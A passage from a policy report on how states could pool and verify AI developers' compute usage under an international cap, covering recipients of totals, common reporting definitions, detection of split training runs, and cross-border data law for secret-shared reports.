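The secretariat would also be an attractive target for spies, because it would hold the totals of every developer in every member state. To reduce this risk, Harack and colleagues propose a data center whose hardware and software all the states have verified and which can run calculations without exposing the data. Staff would then need to see only the results. A member state suspected of a violation might have a seat on the body's board and pay part of its budget, so the agreement should bar it from voting on its own case.

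Compute differs from nuclear material in ways that make the secretariat's job harder. An inspector can still weigh uranium a month later, but a calculation leaves behind only records, such as logs and electricity bills. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons, whereas a compute cap would be of little use unless it bound the United States and China, the leading powers in AI. The Euratom agreement also has an article on not applying safeguards to material for non-peaceful activities. If a compute cap had a similar exemption for military data centers, the total would be too low, and outsiders couldn't tell by how much.

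### All participating states at once, as in bank supervision

The last option is to release the total to every state in the agreement at the same time. Bank supervisors have a similar system, which grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. Hsu (2023), then head of a US bank regulator, recalled in *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference* that during the crisis each supervisor knew how much its own banks would lose if a firm such as Lehman Brothers failed, but none knew the combined loss. The supervisors began to pool their figures, and in 2013 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, took over the work through its International Data Hub.

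Each bank sends its figures to its home supervisor on a common template. The supervisor passes them to the Hub, which stores and analyzes them and sends reports to the participating supervisors. A Financial Stability Board (FSB) consultation paper, *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014), sets out the conditions. (The FSB coordinates financial regulators internationally.) A jurisdiction receives confidential information only if it supplies its own, and it may use what it receives only for specific purposes such as supervision. If a supervisor wants more than the standard reports, the Hub must first get written consent from the supervisors who provided the data. According to the BIS, selected international institutions sometimes receive special reports, but these contain only aggregates, and all the home supervisors must approve them.

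Confidentiality was the main legal difficulty. Tissot and Bese Goksu report in *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects* that the members assessed one another's confidentiality rules before joining. They describe the Hub as the first regular exchange of supervisory data on individual institutions across jurisdictions. They present data sharing as a process of building trust, in which each step has to work before the members consider the next.

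The Financial Stability Board (FSB) was trying to solve a harder version of the problem in derivatives, the contracts that let companies bet on or insure against price changes and defaults. The G20 governments had agreed in 2009 that companies should report every derivative traded outside an exchange to a database called a trade repository. By September 2014, 11 jurisdictions had 25 repositories running or announced, and no authority had access to all the data.

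The consultation paper compared three ways of combining the data. A central database could collect and store copies of all the data. A central index could record where the data were held in local repositories and retrieve them only when an authority needed an answer. Or each authority could continue to collect raw data from every repository and add them up itself. The FSB (2014) concluded that the database and the index were both "highly preferable" to the third option, which met only part of the authorities' needs.

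National laws were an obstacle to either central system. The consultation paper found that repositories in Brazil, India, Russia and Turkey could send data only to national authorities. US law required authorities, including foreign ones, to agree to cover a repository's legal costs before they could get data directly from it. Secrecy laws in some countries could also stop a repository from disclosing information abroad.

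The FSB's *Trade reporting legal barriers* (2018) found that twelve jurisdictions had removed or were removing barriers to access. China had signed an agreement with Hong Kong's monetary authority but still had no legal framework for giving foreign authorities access to its trade repository data, and the FSB asked for clarification. WatersTechnology's *Will there ever be one TR to rule them all?* asked eight sources whether a single global trade repository could ever exist, and the consensus was an emphatic no.

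The Data Hub had an easier task, partly because it covers a few dozen banks instead of a whole market and partly because its data pass through supervisors. According to the FSB's consultation paper, most authorities can share confidential information with foreign counterparts under certain conditions, while repositories usually can't. Data center operators may face similar limits, so they could find it easier to report to their own governments, which would submit the figures to the joint calculation. But D's government could then change 12 into 2, and even a digital signature wouldn't help if the government ordered the operator to sign the false figure.

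If A is the suspected violator, releasing the total to every member prevents A from hiding the result once the calculation is complete. The members can also combine their powers, including A's authority over the company and each host's control of its data centers. The main objection is that giving every member a copy makes espionage easier and a leak likely. Members might also wait for one another to act. The agreement could reduce both problems by limiting what most members learn to whether the developer exceeded the limit, and by setting a deadline for A to respond before the others may act.

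The Hub can also do useful work without full membership, but a compute cap can't. In 2023 the Hub had data from 11 jurisdictions on 25 of the world's most important banks, more than 80% of that group, and on five other banks. Tissot and Bese Goksu note that some major banks are missing because their home jurisdictions don't take part. That coverage is still valuable for studying risks in the banking system, whereas in the compute example, A, B and C together have 89% of the total and still miss the breach. Bank supervisors also share an interest in preventing a crisis, while states under a compute cap may each hope to gain from a breach by their own developer.

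### What each state learns

The table assumes that each state knows what its own operators reported and that the recipients get the total but no other state's figure. It also includes a fifth state, E, which has signed the agreement but hosts none of this developer's data centers.

| Recipient | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home state alone | 109 | Its own 31 | Its own 24 | Its own 12 | Nothing |
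| Every host state | 109 | 109 | 109 | 109 | Nothing |
| International body | Its own 42, and that there was a breach | Its own 31, and that there was a breach | Its own 24, and that there was a breach | Its own 12, and that there was a breach | That there was a breach |
| All participating states | 109 | 109 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

If A had no data centers, it would learn nothing under the host-state rule, even though it has the most power over the developer. The rule should therefore include the home state whether or not it hosts data centers. Under the Data Hub's principle of reciprocity, E could expect to see this developer's total only if it supplied figures for other developers.

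States can combine designs. For a cap between rivals, the most promising combination is to tell all members at once whether the developer passed the limit, and to keep the exact total secret unless it did. A would then be responsible for acting first, while an international body would check the figures. This offers less secrecy than a home-state rule, but no single government could hide a completed result.

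### The clauses a recipient rule needs

The agreement first needs a rule for joint ventures, whose owners can have different home states. Suppose companies from A and B each own half of a venture that uses 30 units, and the company from A uses another 80 itself. If the states divide the venture's compute by ownership, the company from A has 95 units and is under the limit. If they count all of it toward both owners, the company has 110 and is over the limit. Counting it in full is safer, because both owners may be able to use the resulting model. An owner with no access to the model and no say in its training could apply for an exemption. As a tie-break, the total would go to the home state of the company that controls the model's weights, or to both states if both companies control them.

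A developer could also move its headquarters. If it moved from A to D after using 60 units and then used another 49, neither state would count more than 100 under its own jurisdiction, even though the total is 109. The agreement should fix the home state at the start of each period, carry over the earlier compute after a move, and keep the old home state as a second recipient for at least one more period.

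The system must also have a fallback recipient. The three tax conditions are a good starting point for deciding when to use it, since a state may have no law for handling the total, may not have completed the necessary agreements, or may fail to pass the result on. Compute reports need shorter deadlines than tax reports, perhaps days, because a training run can finish within months. The fallback should be part of one agreement among all the states, so that it doesn't depend on a separate treaty with the state that failed. It works only if the remaining custodians can open the result without that state.

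A fallback recipient can't replace a missing figure, though, and in the example the breach goes undetected if any one figure is missing. The agreement should therefore require an alarm whenever a report is missing, and should not allow a partial sum to be released as the total.

The agreement should state what recipients may do with the total. Checking compliance with the cap is the obvious permitted use. Without a restriction, B could also use the total to decide on export controls or to help its own companies compete with A's. The agreement should also state whether recipients may publish the total or pass it to other agencies or to states outside the agreement. Tax Justice Network wants companies to publish their tax reports on their own websites, but publishing compute totals would also reveal them to every competitor.

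Such limits are hard to enforce, particularly against intelligence services, so the surest protection is to release less. If the other states punished misuse by withholding their figures from B, or B retaliated by withholding its own, nobody could calculate the total. It would be better to suspend B's right to receive results while keeping its duty to report.

Finally, the agreement has to specify who may demand the underlying figures after an alarm. The Data Hub's requirement of written consent would let D block an investigation into itself. In a compute agreement, every state should instead consent in advance to a limited disclosure if the total exceeds the limit. The international body, or a set number of states not under suspicion, could then request the figures.

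The investigators can start by asking the developer for its compute by country, and each state would then confirm or dispute its own figure. If the developer claimed 3 units in D but D's operator had reported 12, the investigators would need to examine only D's figure and the records behind it. The agreement should set a deadline for producing those records. Viet Nam's tax rules, for example, give a company 15 working days after a request to file its country-by-country report, according to the OECD's *Country-specific information on Country-by-Country reporting implementation*. Operators would also have to keep their logs long enough to meet such a request.

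## Making figures from different countries addable

The operators in the four states reported 42, 31, 24 and 12 units of compute. The total of 109 is meaningful only if they all counted the same thing, for the same company, over the same months. If B's operator reported how many chips the developer could use, while C's reported how much calculation the chips did, a computer would still add them, and with encrypted figures nobody would notice the mistake. The states therefore have to agree on definitions before anyone submits a report.

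### Capacity available and compute used

Capacity (in FLOP per second, or TPP) differs from compute used (in FLOP) as kilowatts differ from kilowatt-hours. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that a limit on training runs requires a figure for compute used, while a limit on what a cloud company may supply requires a figure for capacity.

An operator can calculate the compute used from four numbers:

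compute used (FLOP) = peak rate of one chip × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

The European Commission (2025) gives developers the same formula in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, but operators can put different numbers into it. Nvidia advertises a peak of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100, which assumes the chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation because they are zero. Without that shortcut, the peak is about 989 trillion.

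Utilization should mean the share of a chip's peak computing speed that it reaches. Common monitoring tools instead show the share of time a chip is doing any work, which can be 95% for a chip running at 40% of its peak. An operator that used the tool's number would then report more than twice as much compute as one with identical machines and customers that used the share of peak.

If an operator can't measure utilization, Avellar and Grunewald suggest multiplying the billed chip-hours by a default value or estimating from power consumption. A default is easier to apply consistently across countries, but it favors efficient developers. With a default of 40%, a developer that reaches 50% utilization would report a fifth less compute than it used.

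### Converting a US limit into an EU one

A chip's TPP is its peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H100's TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, so the US threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP equals about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate of about 750.

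To convert that capacity into FLOP, one also has to know the precision, meaning how many bits the customer uses for each number. The H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. TPP cancels out this difference because it multiplies by the number of bits. The Commission, however, counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The same chips can thus produce two different amounts of compute:

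| 758 H100s at 40% utilization | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 3 × 10^17 | 6 × 10^17 |
| FLOP in 90 days | 2.3 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| Days to reach 10^25 FLOP | 386 | 193 |

The US and EU thresholds therefore flag different customers. Suppose two Chinese companies rent H100s, train with 16-bit numbers and sell their models in Europe. One rents 1,000 chips for 30 days. Its chips total 15.8 million TPP, above the US threshold, but it performs about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. The other rents 700 chips for 420 days. It stays below the US threshold but passes the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

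The states also can't add capacity figures unless they are for the same moment. If a developer rents 10 million TPP in B in January and replaces it with the same amount in C in February, it never has 20 million. The states can, however, add FLOP from any part of the agreed period.

### What counts as training

If the agreement limits all of a developer's compute, operators can count everything its chips do. If it limits only training, the states must decide which work counts as training. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, so the other stages hardly affected the count. Developers now use much more compute to generate synthetic data and to train models to reason.

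The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed them all to find the ten. The compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download doesn't count. Developers can also leave out compute used for failed experiments, safety evaluations, larger models whose outputs are used to train a smaller one, and reward models, which score another model's answers during training.

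A hypothetical project shows how much this matters. Amounts are again in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU threshold is 10.

| Activity | Compute used | Counted under the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 | 6 |
| Private synthetic data, mostly discarded | 2 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| Failed experiments | 4 | 0 |
| Reward model | 1 | 0 |
| Safety evaluations | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 9 |

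The operator would correctly report 15 units and the developer would correctly report 9.

The developers' position on failed work is close to the Commission's. *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches of a model because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. It also recommends that developers report only the best variant of each underlying model in a fixed period, such as six months. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research center, instead proposes counting all compute that directly contributes to updating a deployed model's parameters and allowing exclusions only under clear criteria.

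The Forum has a good argument if the number is used to predict what one model can do, since an abandoned branch doesn't make that model more capable. The argument is weaker for a cap between rival states, because developers learn from failed experiments and an operator can't tell from its logs whether a customer later threw the results away. Every exclusion also lets developers move compute into a category that outsiders can't check. A cap on all compute avoids this problem, but it also restricts safety evaluations and ordinary service to users.

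Operators and developers can arrive at different counts even for a single training run. A developer can estimate the compute for many language models as 6 × parameters × training tokens (the word fragments a model reads). About a third of this compute produces predictions, and the rest works out how to adjust the weights. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Recalculating all of them repeats the prediction step, so the chips do about 8 operations per parameter and token instead of 6. The Commission and the Forum both exclude the repeated work, but an operator who measures the chips will include it and report about a third more.

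It is also unclear which company fine-tuning compute should be attributed to. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* adds that if the company can't know that amount and the original model carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. Totals by developer would be simpler if all fine-tuning compute were assigned to the company that rented the chips.

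The states also need a common margin of error. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, partly because developers may have to make them before training ends. With that margin, if 109 units are reported, the true figure could be anywhere from 76 to 142. If the four operators' errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, leaving a margin of about 18 units, still twice the 9 units by which the developer exceeded the limit. Errors that all operators share, such as a default utilization that is too low, don't cancel out.

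### One report for each chip

A single data center can involve several companies. Before its repeal, the AI Diffusion Rule allowed for different parties owning the building, owning the chips, providing security and using the compute, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Suppose that in state D a property company owns the building, a cloud company owns the chips, and a reseller has the contract with the developer. If all three report the same 12 units, D's figure becomes 36 and the total becomes 133. If each leaves the report to the others, D's figure is zero and the total is 97, which is below the limit.

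The agreement should make one company responsible for reporting each chip. The best choice is usually the company that assigns chips to customers, which in the example is the cloud company, because its logs show which chips ran and for how long. The reseller would have to tell it which developer is the final customer, much as the US rule requires companies, in Katten's words, to look through the direct customer. If the reseller is in B and the chips are in D, the report should go to D, where inspectors could find the machines.

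The same rule would help with developers that rent out their own chips. xAI trains its own models and also rents chips to Anthropic, so it should report the chips Anthropic uses under Anthropic's name and subtract them from its own figure.

Comparing a site's reported chip-hours with the maximum its chips could have run can catch some double counting. There are 2,160 hours in 90 days, so 1,000 chips can run for at most 2.16 million chip-hours. If the reports on a site with 1,000 chips add up to 3 million for that period, somebody has counted the same work twice or left chips off the inventory. D's authority would have to check the underlying reports before the figures go into a calculation that hides them.

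### The same months

Companies close their books at different times, and an operator may want to use its billing periods for reporting. Suppose A, B and D report for January to March, C's operator reports for December to February, and the developer did all its work in C in March. C's figure is then zero instead of 24, and the total is 85. The 24 units appear in the next round, but by then the developer may have cut back elsewhere. In that case, neither total would show that it had broken the limit.

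The states can prevent this by setting a common calendar and time zone, and by having operators split any job that runs past the end of a reporting period according to when the chips did the work. Even then, a developer could use 90 units in late March and another 90 in early April, and these would fall in different quarterly totals. Monthly reports would let the recipient calculate a total for any three consecutive months. They would also require more reporting and produce more totals from which someone could try to work out an individual operator's figure.

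### The same company

Operators must also recognize when customers with different names belong to the same developer. A developer may rent compute through its parent in one country, a research subsidiary in another and a newly founded company in a third. Avellar and Grunewald propose that, in high-risk cases, exporters collect the customer's legal name, registration number, parent companies, beneficial owners and each shareholder's percentage stake. These details would also be useful for a compute report, but the states would need a common rule for deciding which companies belong to the same group.

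One possible rule for deciding which companies belong to a developer's group comes from US export controls. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended restrictions on listed companies to affiliates in which one or more of them together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. The bureau suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025). Under the same rule, a company would belong to a developer's group if two of the developer's subsidiaries each owned 30% of it. A percentage alone would miss a company in which the developer owns 40% but makes all the decisions, so the agreement should also cover control by contract.

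Financial regulators already identify companies with the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code whose public register can also show a company's parents. Operators could use it to look up a customer's group. Scrambling this public code with a standard formula wouldn't hide a developer's identity, because there are so few large developers that anyone could scramble all their codes and look for a match. To keep developers' names out of the reports, a registrar could instead issue each group a random code and give it to every operator that supplies the group. All operators must use the same code for a group, or the custodians won't know which figures to add. The registrar would also need to update the codes after mergers and keep the old ones on file.

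A common code can't expose a front company whose owners nobody has identified. Operators would still have to look for other signs, such as who pays the bills.

### Recognizing one run among several suppliers

If the agreement limits only a developer's total compute, nobody has to know which jobs belong to the same training run. A limit on single training runs is harder to check, because a developer could divide a run among suppliers. Seferis and Fist argue that dividing a run this way is probably detectable, and compare it to breaking up bank transactions to avoid a report.

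Seferis and Fist base their argument on five assumptions. Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest training runs. These companies can record each job's hardware, duration and data traffic without reading the customer's code. They know who their customers are, and they report large jobs to one another or to a regulator. Finally, the developer wants its model within about 18 months. Seferis and Fist consider the system effective if evading it would stretch the run to three years or more, because the developer would fall behind.

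The cloud company first compares each job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines with set thresholds. It labels the job as training if all three exceed their thresholds, and as potentially training if only some do. The operations threshold for a single job has to be far below the legal one, so that parts of a larger run are still detected. Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 operations where the law sets 10^26. The method then collects the same customer's jobs from all suppliers and adds up those that followed one another, as well as those that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the combined compute or speed is too high, the customer faces an inspection.

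Seferis and Fist claim that this would detect both kinds of division, as well as training that a customer disguises as other work. They reason that a disguise can add activity but can't remove the calculation that training requires. The sites in a divided run also have to exchange updates. Researchers have cut this traffic about 500-fold for small models, using four servers with eight chips each. Seferis and Fist expect that even a 1,000-fold cut would leave noticeable traffic for the largest models.

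They support these claims with reasoning but haven't tested the method on data-center records. They acknowledge that the method would fail if the parts of a run could train almost independently, and that the public records of cloud jobs don't represent the largest training runs. They also cite estimates that the compute developers need for a given capability falls each year to about a third of the previous year's amount, so regulators would have to keep lowering the thresholds.

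Some of the assumptions look weaker in late 2026. Under the method, outside data traffic is suspicious because a training job normally has little of it, but developers now also train models to use websites and other online tools. Erben and colleagues note that newer training methods rely heavily on the kind of calculation used for inference, which makes training and inference harder to tell apart. Startups and a Bitcoin miner now help supply leading developers, so a list of fewer than ten cloud companies could leave out sites that matter, although Seferis and Fist say the exact number isn't important.

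Seferis and Fist regard coordination between jurisdictions as the main obstacle. That coordination would also have to cover what counts as a job, a customer and an operation. Until governments agree, a regulator could apply the method perfectly to the suppliers it can see and still miss the rest of the run.

### Auditing what each customer received

Avellar and Grunewald propose a simpler system, *compute provisioning audits*, in which nobody would have to identify training runs. A cloud company would add up the FLOP used by all of a customer's jobs and compare the total with the chip-hours it billed. Twice a year, it would report each customer's total, along with billing and utilization records, to the Bureau of Industry and Security or to accredited auditors. Because a customer could spread its work over several suppliers, the proposal also calls for cloud companies to share information,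 as banks do to detect fraud.

This comes closer to what the four states need, and operators already have most of the data. But Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits' effectiveness as only medium because a sophisticated customer could evade them. They base this rating on judgment rather than tests. Because their proposal concerns US export controls, it also doesn't settle how companies under rival governments would share information.

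An international cap would need more frequent reports. Seferis and Fist put a typical large training run at about 100 days, so a half-yearly report might arrive after the run had finished. To be less intrusive, the audits might cover only customers above a certain level of use in high-risk countries. In the example, a reporting threshold of 15 units per operator would leave out D's 12 and hide the breach. States might have to register fairly small chip clusters for the same reason.

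### A model reporting record

A common record would let operators in all four states apply these definitions the same way. In the version below, D's cloud company reports its 12 units for the first quarter of 2027. The joint calculation needs only the compute figure, the developer code and the period, plus the capacity figure if the agreement also limits capacity. The company or D's authority keeps the rest in case of an investigation.

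| Field | Entry | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Record number and version | D-0117, version 1 | A correction replaces the earlier figure instead of adding to it |
| Operator and site | Cloud company's identifier, site in D | One company and one state answer for the chips |
| Developer code | Random code issued to the corporate group | Custodians can match figures from different suppliers |
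| Direct customer | Reseller's legal name and registration number | Investigators can trace the contract |
| Period | 1 January to 31 March 2027, in UTC | All figures cover the same 90 days |
| Chips | 4,000 Nvidia H100s | An inspector can count them |
| Peak rate | 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second | Excludes the advertised figure that assumes zeros |
| Active time | 2,106 hours per chip | Can't exceed 2,160 |
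| Utilization | 40% of peak, measured | Distinguishes a measurement from a default |
| Compute used | 11,997 × 10^21 FLOP | The product of the four factors, about 12 units |
| Highest capacity available | 63 million TPP | Needed for a limit on capacity |
| Type of work | Mostly training, operator's estimate | Needed for a limit on training only |
| Margin of error | 5% | Shows how far the total can support a finding |

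The compute figure is a whole number, in units of 10^21 FLOP, because the cryptographic methods add whole numbers and don't check units. If D entered 12 and A entered 42,000 instead of 42, the total would be 42,012 rather than 54. An operator that supplied nothing to the developer should enter zero, so that the states can tell it apart from one that failed to report.

The developer could file a matching declaration in advance. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that companies share a large run's expected start and end dates and its expected compute with the public or with trusted partners, such as their home governments. If a developer announced a run of 60 units and the operators' training figures totaled 90, investigators would know from the declared dates which months to examine. They would first have to rule out a difference in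 definitions, such as an operator counting failed experiments that the developer had left out.

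## Sending shares abroad under data-localization law

Suppose state C is China. Its operator has a finished record showing that it supplied the developer with 24 units. The operator splits that figure into four shares and sends one to a custodian in China and the other three to custodians in A, B and D.

One share alone reveals nothing about the 24, but anyone who holds all four can add them up and read it.

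None of the Chinese, EU, US or Malaysian laws discussed here mentions such shares, and no court is publicly known to have ruled on whether sending one abroad counts as exporting the underlying record. An operator in the EU, the United States or Malaysia can probably send a share of an ordinary company figure today. An operator in China probably can too, provided the authorities haven't classified the figure and the custodian isn't a foreign court or law-enforcement body. States that want a dependable system would need more legal certainty than this.

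### Content or origin

Lawyers could classify a share by its content, as a meaningless number to which hardly any export rule applies. They could also classify it by its origin, as part of a restricted record. An official who wants to stop the export could compare the share to a quarter of a secret map, which is still secret. The comparison is flawed, because a quarter of a map shows a quarter of the territory, while a share is meaningless on its own.

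Whether foreign custodians can read the figure depends on how many shares they hold and how many are needed to open it. If any two custodians can open a result, A and B can reconstruct China's 24 without asking anyone in China, so the operator has in effect exported the figure in pieces. If all four must take part, the foreign custodians can't read the figure from their shares alone. An operator that wants to rely on the content argument should therefore make sure that the foreign custodians together always hold fewer shares than the threshold. The drawback is that the custodian at home can then block the result by withholding its share.

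The legal argument is weaker for the other method, in which operators encrypt their figures and custodians divide the key. *Recommendations 01/2020* (2021), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU privacy regulators, tells exporters of personal data to consider that a foreign authority may store encrypted data until it can decrypt them. The EDPB makes an exception for methods that are "information theoretically secure", meaning that no amount of computing power can break them. Secret sharing has this property, but common public-key encryption doesn't. But operators usually encrypt the shares to send them over the internet, so a spy who recorded all four transmissions and later broke that encryption could recover the 24.

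The total also crosses the border, and A, B and D could combine their own figures and subtract them from it to get China's. A legal review that covers only the shares would miss this.

### Why privacy law is seldom the main obstacle

Most data-export law that companies deal with protects personal data. A compute report mainly concerns companies and machines, and EU privacy law doesn't generally protect information about companies. Some fields can identify people, such as those naming a customer's beneficial owners or a reseller who is a sole trader, but these can stay in the country because the joint calculation doesn't need them.

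Other laws matter more than data-localization law. A government may treat AI capacity as a national security matter and restrict the compute figure as important data or a state secret. It may also forbid companies to answer foreign authorities without permission, in which case who is asking matters more than what the answer contains.

Trade secrets are easier to deal with. Rivals would benefit from knowing how much a developer spends on compute, and the developer's contract with the operator probably forbids disclosing it. A single share reveals nothing, but a strictly worded contract might also cover anything the operator derives from customer records. Contracts generally allow disclosures that the law requires, so if the operator's own country required reporting, the contract would usually permit it. An operator that joins a voluntary trial should get the developer's consent first.

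### China's rules on important data

Article 31 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2021) applies special rules to exports of *important data* that a company collected or produced while operating in China. A company that breaks these rules can face a fine of up to 10 million yuan and lose its business license. Responsible managers can face fines of up to 1 million yuan.

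Under the State Council's *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2024), in force since January 2025, data count as "important" if leaking, altering, destroying or misusing them could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. DLA Piper's *China's free trade zone negative lists* (2026) calls the statutory definition "notoriously broad" and finds that industry-specific standards remain largely general.

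This definition helps the operator because it depends on harm, and leaking one random number harms nobody. But Chinese regulators have already restricted some data because of what people could infer by combining them. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Data Export Management List* (2025) identifies data that companies in the city's free-trade zone may export only under conditions. Its section on cars requires a security assessment for traffic data and street images that someone could pool and analyze to infer sensitive military or government sites. It also covers data that show how an area's charging network is running. A regulator could easily extend this reasoning from cars to the utilization of AI chips, and then to shares that foreign custodians can combine.

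At present the operator can defend sending shares abroad without an assessment on procedural grounds. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024), a company doesn't have to seek an assessment for important data unless the authorities have told it that its data are important or have announced this publicly. The State Council's regulation contains the same exemption. Pilot free-trade zones can also draw up their own lists of restricted data, and companies there can export anything else without an assessment.

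The defense is weaker than it looks. Livingston and Nunlist, in *Navigating China's new guidelines for exporting 'important data'*, warn that foreign companies have misread the 2024 change. Companies still have to identify important data and declare them to the authorities, so an operator that suspects its figures qualify can't leave them undeclared. The authorities can also reclassify compute figures at any time, and an international cap would give them a reason to do so.

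If they did, the operator would have to apply through its provincial cyberspace office for a security assessment by the national office. A favorable result lasts three years, enough for 12 quarterly reporting rounds, and the operator can then ask for an extension. The State Council limits the export to the purpose, method, scope, type and scale described in the assessment. Adding a custodian in a new country, or switching from quarterly to monthly reports, could therefore require the operator to apply again.

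### Foreign authorities and state secrets

Article 36 of the Data Security Law is a greater danger to the operator. It forbids anyone in China to provide data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. The ban isn't limited to important data. Read literally, it covers any data, including a share, even if the share reveals nothing. Fines reach 1 million yuan, or 5 million if the consequences are serious.

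The choice of custodian therefore matters. A university or statistics office in state A is probably not a law-enforcement body, while an agency that prosecutes export-control violations very likely is. An international secretariat would be harder to classify, especially if its findings led to penalties. The operator could avoid the problem for the shares by choosing a neutral custodian, but the same question would arise for the total if A's regulator received it and used it to fine the developer.

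State secrets fall under a separate law, the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). It covers matters whose disclosure could harm national security and interests, including secrets about economic development, science and technology. The national secrecy department sets the exact scope, alone or with other central authorities, and the Central Military Commission sets it for military secrets. An operator therefore can't tell from the statute alone whether its utilization figures are secret. Once officials have classified them, it would be reckless to send even one share abroad and hope that a court accepted the mathematical argument that a single share doesn't reveal the figures.

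The 2024 revision also covers data that become secret when combined, according to two law firms' commentaries, Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* and Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection* (2024). Suppose 20 Chinese operators each supply the developer with a little over one unit. The individual figures might not be secret, but their sum of 24 could be. The system should therefore avoid producing a national subtotal it doesn't need. The 20 operators could each feed their shares straight into the international calculation.

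This conflicts with an arrangement that otherwise looked attractive, in which operators report to their own government, which then submits the figures. In China, the reports might then become *work secrets*, which are sensitive information held by state bodies that falls short of a state secret. The Data Security Law also requires state bodies not to disclose trade secrets and confidential business information that they obtain in their work. But the government is the one party that can authorize its own disclosure, so this arrangement is slow to set up but fairly secure once in place.

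Shares sent to China raise the opposite worry, because Article 35 obliges organizations to cooperate when the police or security services need data for national security or a criminal investigation. Operators elsewhere should assume that the Chinese government can read every share held there. This does no harm as long as the government can't also get the remaining shares. The same precaution makes sense for shares held in Washington.

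### The EU, the United States and Malaysia

The EU has no general ban on sending company data abroad, but Article 32 of its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, restricts foreign governments' access to non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. Providers must take adequate technical, organizational and legal measures to prevent access that would conflict with EU or national law. A foreign order to hand over such data is enforceable if it rests on an international agreement. Without one, a provider facing a conflict with EU law may comply only if the foreign legal system meets certain conditions, including requiring the order to be specific and proportionate and letting a court review the provider's objection. The provider must then hand over as little data as it can.

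If A's regulator ordered a German operator to send its shares to Washington, these conditions would have to be met first. If German law required the operator to send them under a treaty, there would be little to object to. Article 32 therefore causes more trouble for a system that one powerful state imposes on everyone's operators than for one that states agree on. The Commission proposed changes to the Data Act in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, so an operator should check the wording in force before relying on these details.

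The US Justice Department's rule on bulk data, in effect since April 2025, prohibits or restricts transactions that give China, Russia and four other countries access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data or to certain government-related data. It applies even if the data are anonymized or encrypted, which clearly rejects the content argument. An American hospital that split its patient records into shares and sent one to Beijing couldn't safely assume that the rule didn't apply.

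This rule doesn't cover compute figures, because it expressly excludes data that don't relate to an individual, even if the data are trade secrets. An American operator could send a Chinese custodian a share of its 42-unit figure without breaking the rule, and on the face of it could send the figure itself. The officials who wrote the rule were worried about blackmail and tracking, not corporate compute records.

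American export controls come closer to the content approach. Sending unclassified technical data abroad doesn't count as an export if the sender encrypts the data from end to end to a set standard and doesn't deliberately store them in Russia or an arms-embargoed country such as China. A bare compute figure is unlikely to count as controlled technology, but the exception is still a useful precedent because it depends partly on whether others can read the data. Its location condition, however, would exclude a custodian in China, whose participation a US–Chinese agreement needs.

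Malaysia hosts many Chinese developers' chips. Its Personal Data Protection Act covers personal data in commercial transactions, so an operator's figure for a corporate customer falls outside it. However, the Official Secrets Act 1972 lets ministers and the officials they appoint classify official documents. If a ministry collected compute reports and classified them, officials would need authorization to share them. As in China, an operator may be freer to share a figure before the government collects it.

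### When a report identifies people

Some compute reports will contain personal data despite the advice to leave it out, for instance when a small developer trades under its founder's name. An EU operator that wants to split such a report among custodians abroad can consult the fifth use case in the EDPB's recommendations, "split or multi-party processing". The recommendations describe technical measures that could make it lawful to transfer data to countries whose authorities have more access to it than EU law accepts.

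In the use case, a company splits personal data into pieces, none of which is enough to reconstruct any of the data, and sends each piece to an independent processor in a different country. The processors may calculate jointly, as long as none of them learns anything new. Each returns its result to the company, which combines them. The EDPB accepts this as an effective safeguard on several conditions. The company must have analyzed what foreign authorities already know and found that they still couldn't link a piece to a person. The calculation must also be secure against *active adversaries*, participants who break the rules of the protocol rather than only trying to learn from the data they receive.

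Simple secret sharing fails that last test because a custodian can add 50 to the sum it announces and raise the total to 159 without anyone noticing. Cryptographers have versions that detect such tampering, and a compute system would have to use one of them.

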